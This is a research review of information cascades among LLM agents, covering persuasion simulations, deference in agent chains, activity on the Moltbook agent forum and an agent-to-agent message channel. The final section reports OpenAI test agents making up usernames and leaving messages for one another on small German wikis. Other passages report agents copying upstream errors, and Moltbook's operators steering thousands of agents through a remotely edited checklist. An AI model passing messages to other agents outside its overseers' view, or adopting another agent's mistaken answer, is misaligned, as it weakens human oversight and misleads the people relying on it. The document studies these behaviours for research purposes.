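The agents' weaker response at high k must therefore come from how the model interprets a statement such as "6 out of 152". This is close to Watts's explanation that people who receive many signals give less weight to each. A pattern usually attributed to divided attention can thus arise without it. The result doesn't show whether agents also divide their attention when their feeds contain many posts.

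A real harness would add a second effect. Suppose it passes on each of the three opportunities in the earlier example with probability 0.1, because other posts usually take the space. The chance that the agent has shared after three exposures then falls from 56.8 percent to

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 6.9 percent

If busier agents also received a smaller fraction of their contacts' posts, hubs would become harder to reach, and the advantage of the network with hubs might disappear. Predicting cascades in a deployed system would require both the agents' measured response and the rate at which the harness delivers posts to them.

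The wording of the prompt is another limitation. The instruction to maximise engagement encourages agents to side with their contacts, and the prompt describes sharers as supporters. Baumann and Starnini tested only one prompt, so the shape of f may depend as much on the wording as on the model.

Other models have different thresholds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what percentage of their peers disagreed with them on a yes-or-no question. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70 percent disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when a minority disagreed. The threshold also depended on whether the agent was moving from yes to no or from no to yes. These are older models and a different task, but their thresholds differ enough that one should not expect Mistral 7B's tipping points to hold for other agents.

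### Direct and relayed influence

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* measures both sharing and belief change, since a post can spread without changing anyone's mind. It uses the persuasion simulation whose feed is described in an earlier section, and covers 4,400 runs with four models, five networks and 55 policy statements. In every run, one agent argued for a statement, and in half the runs a second agent argued against it. After each of ten rounds, the researchers asked every other agent how strongly it agreed with the statement and converted the model's probabilities for seven possible answers into a belief score between 0 and 1.

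They then related each change in belief to the posts the agent had received. An exposure was direct if a persuader wrote the post, and relayed if the persuader's message came through another agent who leaned the same way at the time. The table shows the change in belief associated with one additional exposure when two persuaders competed, as a range across the four models.

| Source of the message | Direct | Relayed |
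|---|---|---|
| Agent arguing for the statement | +0.0025 to +0.0055 | −0.0003 to +0.0005 |
| Agent arguing against it | −0.0037 to −0.0069 | −0.0004 to −0.0053 |

Agents received about 50 direct exposures from each side during a run. Together, these correspond to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent. The associations with direct exposure kept their signs in all four models and in every version of the analysis. Relayed messages from the opponent correspond to a total shift of only 0.015 to 0.053. Their association lost statistical significance when the analysis accounted for differences between networks and topics, but regained it when the analysis also accounted for the agent's previous belief.

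The evidence that agents pass on influence as well as text is suggestive but not strong, because the researchers didn't assign exposures at random and they set each agent's initial belief by how close it was to the persuaders in the network. Agents near a persuader thus differed from other agents in both their starting opinions and the posts they tended to receive.

With only one persuader, the number of exposures had almost no consistent association with changes in belief, yet many agents changed their beliefs. Among agents running on GPT-4o, 53 percent moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader's side and ended up on it. Perhaps posts after the first few added little, or agents may have received such similar numbers of posts that the analysis couldn't separate their effects.

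Network density also seemed to matter. With one persuader, between 22 and 52 percent of agents in the densest network moved towards the persuader, compared with 69 to 83 percent in the other networks. The researchers suggest that dense networks dilute a single source's influence. A simpler explanation may be that agents in the dense network had less room to move, because they were all close to the persuader and nearly all of them agreed with the statement at the start. With two persuaders, when initial beliefs were more balanced, agents in the dense network were more likely than those in the other networks to move towards the supporter.

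When the persuaders competed, the agents' average beliefs ended close to what the model answered with no network, persona or feed. That independent answer thus seems to strongly influence the outcome when agents hear both sides.

A record of reposts would have missed much of the influence behind these changes, and so would a search of the agents' text. With one persuader, reposts made up only 5 percent of the actions of GPT-4o agents that had received the persuader's content directly, compared with 13 percent otherwise. GPT-4.1 agents mostly used likes. Agents wrote that they had changed their minds in only 0.18 percent of messages.

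### Do larger models agree too readily?

Agents in companies often work in a chain, where each one reads the previous agent's decision and its reasons. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, claim that larger models make such chains worse. In their tests, four agents with different roles, such as risk manager and consumer advocate, assess loan applications in turn. The researchers report that small models agreed with each other about 90 percent of the time and corrected 20 percent of errors, while models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9 percent of the time and corrected under 0.1 percent of errors.

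These figures appear to conflict with the finding that more capable models herd less when choosing songs, but Bajaj and colleagues provide little data to support them. They present no table of agreement or error correction, and they don't define an error or a correction. Their detailed results are approval rates for 5,760 invented applications, with the four roles in different orders.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
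|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Changing the order moved the approval rate by 59 points with the small model and by about 21 points with the larger ones. By this measure, larger models were less sensitive to who went first, although Bajaj and colleagues write that the sensitivity does not shrink with scale. Their main text gives narrower ranges than the appendix for both Llama models and lists a fourth model, Mistral 7B, that the appendix omits.

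The approval rates are hard to reconcile with near-total copying. The first agent in a chain sees only the application. If the others almost always repeat its decision, the chain's approval rate should be close to that of the first role working alone. Changing the order could then shift the rate by 21 points only if the roles differed by about that much on their own. Bajaj and colleagues write that the roles' individual approval rates are much closer together than the rates in the chains.

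Agents can agree more often because they are more accurate, so high agreement would not by itself show that they defer to one another. Two agents that answer yes-or-no questions independently agree on 52 percent of them if each is right 60 percent of the time, and on about 90 percent if each is right 95 percent of the time. Bajaj and colleagues also ran a version in which the four roles decide separately. It could provide the independent baseline, but they report only approval rates for it.

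Their chains also differ from the informational cascades studied in economics, in which each person has private information. All four agents see the same application, so when they copy one another, the group loses only the different judgments their roles might have led them to make.

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured error correction more directly in *Detection Without Correction*. They had three copies of a model debate maths and science questions for five rounds and recorded how often an agent changed its answer between rounds. The rate ranged from 1.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems to 21 percent for GPT-4.1 on competition problems. Between 53 and 94 percent of the new answers were wrong.

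Multiplying the rate at which each model changed its answers by the fraction of changes that were right gives corrections in about 0.4 to 3.3 percent of all answers per round. That is low, but the total includes answers that were already right, so the share of errors corrected must be higher. It is well above the 0.1 percent that Bajaj and colleagues report for large models.

These debates partly support the idea that better models revise their answers less often. On the difficult maths problems, the small GPT-4.1 nano changed its answer 13 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 9 percent of the time. But better models also have fewer mistakes to fix and fewer disagreements to prompt a change. Gemini 2.5 Flash was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 on the same problems but changed its answers about a seventh as often, so something other than capability must account for much of the difference.

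*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that one agent's error can override another's correct judgment. The study covers a single handoff, in which the second agent receives its own evidence and a message containing the first agent's answer. Without the message, the second agent answered correctly in 2,667 cases. Adding the message made 297 of these answers (11.1 percent) wrong. The rate reached 32 percent for one combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 failures examined closely, the second agent had adopted the first agent's exact mistake.

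Neither hiding the message's source nor letting the second agent answer before seeing the message made a measurable difference. The message's conclusion alone had an effect in four of nine tests, and supporting reasons strengthened that effect. Removing messages altogether would be a poor remedy, because correct ones helped a great deal. A more capable first agent made fewer errors, which reduced the number of overridden answers but did not eliminate them.

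This suggests how both claims about capability could be partly right. An agent in the song experiment saw only a count, which a capable model can weigh against its own reading of the lyrics. An agent in a chain sees an argument, and more capable models probably write more convincing arguments, including for wrong answers. It is unknown whether this added persuasiveness outweighs their better judgment as readers. The method of Gong and colleagues could settle the question for longer chains by recording what each agent answers alone, introducing an error at the start and counting how many later agents restore the right answer.

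## What AI agents did on Moltbook

Researchers chose the networks, posts and prompts in the simulations described so far. Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is much less controlled. It works like Reddit. Agents belonging to thousands of people post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts, vote posts and comments up or down, and follow one another, while humans are supposed only to watch.

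The studies of Moltbook count comments and votes, not reshares, so they provide evidence about how much attention posts get but little about how far a message travels from agent to agent.

### How an agent reads the site

Agents connect to Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source harness that runs on the owner's computer. The owner first sends the agent a link to a file called skill.md, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The file explains how to install the site's other files, register an account, read and post. The owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). *Form Without Function* analyzes 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days.

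The file also has the agent add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a list of tasks that OpenClaw works through on a timer. At each visit, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it by looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The checklist specified a visit every four hours until 5 February, and every 30 minutes after that. Moltbook's operators can therefore change what thousands of agents do by editing the checklist.

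Moltbook's instructions let agents sort posts by hot, new, top or rising, and include an example request for 25 posts sorted by "hot". Agents can also request a personal feed, which mixes posts from the agents they follow and the submolts they subscribe to, according to a guide by Shemesh. The server gave researchers' crawlers each post's upvote, downvote and comment counts, but not the voters' names. Agents use the same interface, so they presumably receive these counts too, unless their own harness removes them.

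Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a Reuters report from March 2026 on Meta's acquisition of Moltbook. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), the longest study of the site, reports that Moltbook was still getting roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of new comments a day in October. By then, the number of agents active in a week had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak of about 124,000 during the launch.

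The table assumes that an agent requests the 25 newest posts on the whole site every 30 minutes, and that posts arrive evenly through the day. Even at the October rate, 25 posts is a small part of the site's output.

| Period | New posts a day | Time a post spends among the 25 newest | Share of posts the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in mid-February | 148,897 | 15 seconds | 0.8% |
| Week after 25 February | 31,629 | 68 seconds | 3.8% |
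| Early October | about 10,000 | 3.6 minutes | 12% |

If someone's agent had posted the charger warning in October, about seven in eight agents on this schedule would never have received it, no matter how carefully their models read. Sorting by "hot" would keep some posts available for longer, but agents that requested posts at about the same time would all get mostly the same 25 posts.

### Who is behind the accounts

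De Marzo and colleagues collected 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 agents between 27 January and 6 October. Those agents were about 12 percent of the 1.5 million accounts that the site had reported, and the rest never posted or commented in this period. They also cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each.

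Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of them to just one agent each, and concluded that the site had no bot farms. This seems to conflict with the evidence of mass registration, but both findings can be true if most of the mass-registered accounts never confirmed an owner. The evidence against bot farms is weak in any case. The median linked X account had no followers, and 71 percent had neither a picture nor a description, so one person could easily have made many of them.

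It is also unclear how much the agents decide for themselves. Owners can tell their agents what to write, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the interaction loop. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blogger's early collection of posts, suggests that owners' prompts range from letting the agent choose its subject to giving it text to post word for word. It adds that comments arrive too fast for people to have dictated all of them.

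Some accounts probably don't use a language model for each action. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study, and found that 26 percent of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. One account made 58,995 posts and comments in 40 days, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. It averaged almost 1,500 a day, although the site had introduced a limit of 100 comments a day on 31 January. Short gaps alone don't prove that an account used a script, because an agent could write several comments in one turn and send them together. But an agent following the checklist would find it hard to reach this volume.

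### Popularity and decay

De Marzo and colleagues compared Moltbook with earlier measurements of people on Reddit and Twitter.

| Measure | Exponent on Moltbook | Exponent for people |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the number of discussions falls as their size rises | 2.22 | 1.7–1.9 (Reddit) |
| How fast the number of communities falls as their subscribers rise | 2.40 | about 1.86 (Reddit) |
| Growth of upvotes with the number of comments | 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |
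| Growth of direct replies with the number of comments | 1.03 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Relative growth of a discussion as it ages | −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |

The first row means that a discussion with 1,000 comments is about 166 times rarer than one with 100. The Reddit exponents imply a factor of 50 to 79, so very large discussions are somewhat rarer among agents. A lognormal distribution fits the data better than a power law and falls faster at large sizes, so these discussions are even rarer than the exponent suggests.

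Moltbook's exponent of 2.22 is closer to those of models in which popular items attract more attention (2 or more) than to the 1.5 that competition for screen space produces. This isn't a strong test, because the models count shares, while the Moltbook data count comments, and the same agent can write many comments.

De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with repetitive comments. These made up 0.8 percent of posts but held roughly 10 million comments, about half of the dataset's total. The exponents above exclude these posts.

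To measure decay, De Marzo and colleagues calculated how much a discussion grows in half an hour:

γ(t) = ⟨N(t) / N(t − 30 minutes)⟩ − 1

Here N(t) is the number of comments on a post at age t, and the angle brackets denote an average over posts that already had a comment. With an exponent of −1.23, discussions that grow by 10 percent per half hour when they are one hour old grow by about 0.6 percent per half hour at ten hours. Hodas and Lerman's exponent for the delay before a retweet was similar, at −1.15, but it describes single responses rather than relative growth. The pattern on Moltbook was about the same for posts from each month between February and August.

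### Why upvotes lag behind comments

The agents differ most clearly from people in how upvotes increase with comments (third row of the table). On Moltbook, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about six times as many upvotes, while on Reddit it has about ten times as many. A general reluctance to upvote can't explain this, because it would lower the number of upvotes by the same factor in discussions of every size and leave the exponent at 1.

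De Marzo and colleagues tested four other explanations.

- Larger discussions might attract more downvotes. But downvotes are only 0.31 percent of all votes, and subtracting them leaves the exponent at 0.79.
- Votes might depend on the author's standing. When they grouped authors by karma (a running total of approval), followers and similar measures, the exponent stayed between 0.67 and 0.91 in every group.
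- Upvotes might stop arriving before comments do. Comparing posts at the same age gave exponents of about 0.67, even further from the human value.
- Arguments might attract replies without approval. But discussions with more agreement than disagreement had a slightly lower exponent than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

These tests don't cover the simpler possibility that agents comment repeatedly but vote once. Suppose 10 comments typically come from 10 agents, and 100 comments from 62. If each agent is equally likely to upvote in both cases, upvotes rise about sixfold, as observed. Repeated commenting is common on the site. In 39.5 percent of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, one agent other than the thread's author wrote more than half of the comments. The spam filter removes only the extreme cases. Plotting upvotes against the number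 of different commenters would be an easy way to check this.

### Concentration and the missing votes

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied Moltbook's first 12 days, a period with 20,040 posts and 15,083 active accounts. Upvotes were distributed more unequally across accounts than posts were, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 compared with 0.601. The top 1 percent of accounts received 97 percent of the upvotes. Without those accounts, the coefficient for upvotes falls to 0.786, still higher than for posts.

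The vote counts are doubtful. One post in this dataset has 886,840 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues' dataset covers the same days plus another month, yet its most popular post has 7,858 upvotes, and its 1.3 million posts have 3.2 million upvotes in total. Either the site removed many votes between the two collections, or the posts with those votes were no longer on the site.

The account with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts. Four posts as popular as the top post in the dataset would account for only about 31,000 points. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that someone allocated the karma from outside, but it could also be left over from votes that no longer exist.

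The investor Tunguz lists the most upvoted accounts and describes two of the top three as belonging to the platform or one of its administrators, so some of the concentration in upvotes may reflect the site's own accounts. But the concentration doesn't depend entirely on the early vote counts, since Zerhoudi and colleagues still found a Gini coefficient of 0.90 or 0.93 for upvotes per agent (their paper gives both figures).

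Accounts that started posting early received far more upvotes than later ones. Price and colleagues divided accounts into four equal groups by the time of their first post. Accounts in the earliest group received an average of 1,692 upvotes, and those in the latest group received 1.9. The medians, which a few very high counts can't distort, were 21 and 1.

Later accounts had less time to collect votes, and Price and colleagues did not correct for this. They add that early accounts may have had more skilled owners, promotion by the site or fewer competitors. Fewer competitors would fit a limited-attention explanation well. The site received 4 posts on 28 January and 7,899 on 2 February, so the first posts competed with very few others.

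### Little conversation

Price and colleagues drew a link from each commenter to the author of the post, and found that only about 1 percent of links ran in both directions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3 percent over a longer period. They compare this with 30 to 60 percent in human communities and 22 percent on Twitter, but the Twitter figure counts mutual follows rather than comments. Both Moltbook figures may be too low because the crawlers missed some comments. Even 1 percent is about 18 times what we would expect if agents chose at random whose posts to comment on.

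Both studies found that long chains of replies are rare, but they report different shares of flat threads, in which no comment received a reply. The share was 85.6 percent in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data and 13.2 percent in De Marzo and colleagues' data. However, De Marzo and colleagues looked only at discussions with at least 25 comments, while half of the threads in the other study had no more than two commenters. The studies also cover different dates. From about 1 March, the site's checklist for agents put answering activity on their own posts first, and Zerhoudi and colleagues had only a few days of data after that change.

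*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) considers two interpretations of such results: the site may be a thin imitation of human behaviour online, or agents may have a social life that looks unlike ours. Zerhoudi and colleagues favour the first, and describe comments as generic text triggered by a post's position in the feed. I find the claim about feed position hard to support, because no one recorded the feeds.

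Their main evidence is that comments share few words with the posts they answer. But if a relevant comment has 20 different words and shares 5 of them with a post that has 100 different words, the overlap is only 4 percent by their measure. Content clearly made some difference, since 85 percent of posts with more than 500 words got a response, compared with 17 percent of posts with ten words or fewer.

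### Does limited attention explain these patterns?

De Marzo and colleagues suggest that the same mechanisms govern attention whether the users are people or AI agents. A limited-attention model would predict the decay and the unequal popularity, but several other causes would also produce them.

Sorting alone could make a few posts popular, even if agents ignored every count and read all the posts in a list equally well. If agents request 25 posts at a time, a post loses most of its readers when it drops out of the list. If they sort by "hot", early votes keep a post in the list, where it can collect more votes.

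Check-in times could also shape the decay. If every agent visited every 30 minutes and received the same posts, most responses would come within half an hour. A long tail appears if some agents visit twice an hour, others once a day, and others only when their owners turn on the computer. The decay was stable from month to month, but that doesn't show whether check-in times matter, because even the February posts in that comparison were made after the switch to half-hourly visits.

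The switch to more frequent visits is less useful as a natural experiment than it might seem. It should have raised the share of posts with any comment, but the share fell from 90 to 32 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a flood of new posts, which would resemble divided attention. However, the total number of comments also fell, from 2.2 million on the busiest day in early February to fewer than 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. If agents had only spread the same effort over more posts, the total would have stayed up.

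Other effects come from the site's instructions. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 63 percent of all posts were in one submolt, m/general. Every posting example in the instruction files used it as the destination, and 64 percent of its posts were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. The popularity of m/general is therefore poor evidence of the agents' preferences.

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue more generally that agents do what is on the checklist and ignore advice elsewhere. The site added upvoting to the checklist around 1 March. The share of comments with an upvote then rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, and the share of posts with one fell slightly, so this example is weak evidence for their claim. The site also changed several things within days of each other, and no group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison.

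A shared model is another possible cause. In the song experiment, agents concentrated on the same songs without seeing any counts, because they had similar tastes. The same could happen on Moltbook if many agents use the same model, but this is hard to check because only 1.5 percent of agents name their model in their profile. Price and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned from human text to defer to popular accounts, and that their agreeable manner may keep them from challenging those accounts.

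De Marzo and colleagues also warn that, because popularity is unequal, misinformation on such a network has no tipping point to overcome and can reach everyone through the hubs. As the earlier calculation for hubs showed, that result depends on well-connected agents responding to each message as readily as others do. The exponents for comments and subscribers don't show whether they do so on Moltbook.

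### Records that could settle the question

Separating these causes would take four kinds of record for each visit:

- the posts that the server sent, in order, with the counts attached to each
- the part of that list that the agent's harness passed on to the model
- everything the agent did next, including its votes and decisions not to respond
- the model, the owner's instructions, and whether a person or a script chose the action

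Moltbook could log the first of these and the votes, but only the owners' harnesses could supply the second. None of the studies discussed here has either. Researchers can use post times to reconstruct a newest-first feed, much as Hodas and Lerman did for Twitter, but they don't know which agents requested that order. They also can't rebuild the "hot" list from De Marzo and colleagues' vote records, which contain about one reading per post per day.

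Even with complete logs, researchers could not separate the effect of a post's position from the effect of its appeal, so the site would also have to shuffle the order of posts for one random sample of visits and hide the counts for another.

### A channel without a ranked feed

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left messages for one another on a few small German wikis. One of the wikis was DseWiki, a little-used site about programming (Fortune, 2026). The agents made up usernames and posted by sending ordinary web requests that created a page or added text to an existing one. The wikis had no votes, and the agents didn't use a directory. To find messages, an agent could look at a list of recent edits, newest first, or guess a page's name.

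*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reconstructs that list for each time an agent wrote on a page that was new to it. When agents added to an existing page, 89 percent of the pages they chose appeared among the last 100 edits, and the typical choice had last changed nine edits earlier. An agent had about a one-in-five chance of choosing a page that took up a fifth of the list.

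Current visibility can be compared with past popularity on the wiki, but not on Moltbook. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, an agent was about eight times as likely to choose a page with ten lines in the list as a page with one. When pages had similar numbers of lines, the chance of being chosen roughly doubled once a page had a few earlier writers, then stayed level up to about 50 writers.

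A simple simulation reproduced the unequal popularity of the pages. Each agent either created a page, with probability 0.26, or picked one of the last 100 edits at random and wrote on the page it had changed. In the simulation, 2.8 percent of pages attracted at least 20 writers, compared with 3.1 percent on the wiki. Each edit puts a page back at the top of the list of recent edits, much as a retweet did for a tweet on Twitter in 2010, so a few pages can attract many more writers than the rest without votes or a preference for popular pages.

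The good fit doesn't prove that agents picked lines at random. Agents with the same task were often active at the same time, so a page may have appeared often in the list because it was about the next agent's task. The record contains what each agent wrote and could have seen, but not which pages it opened.
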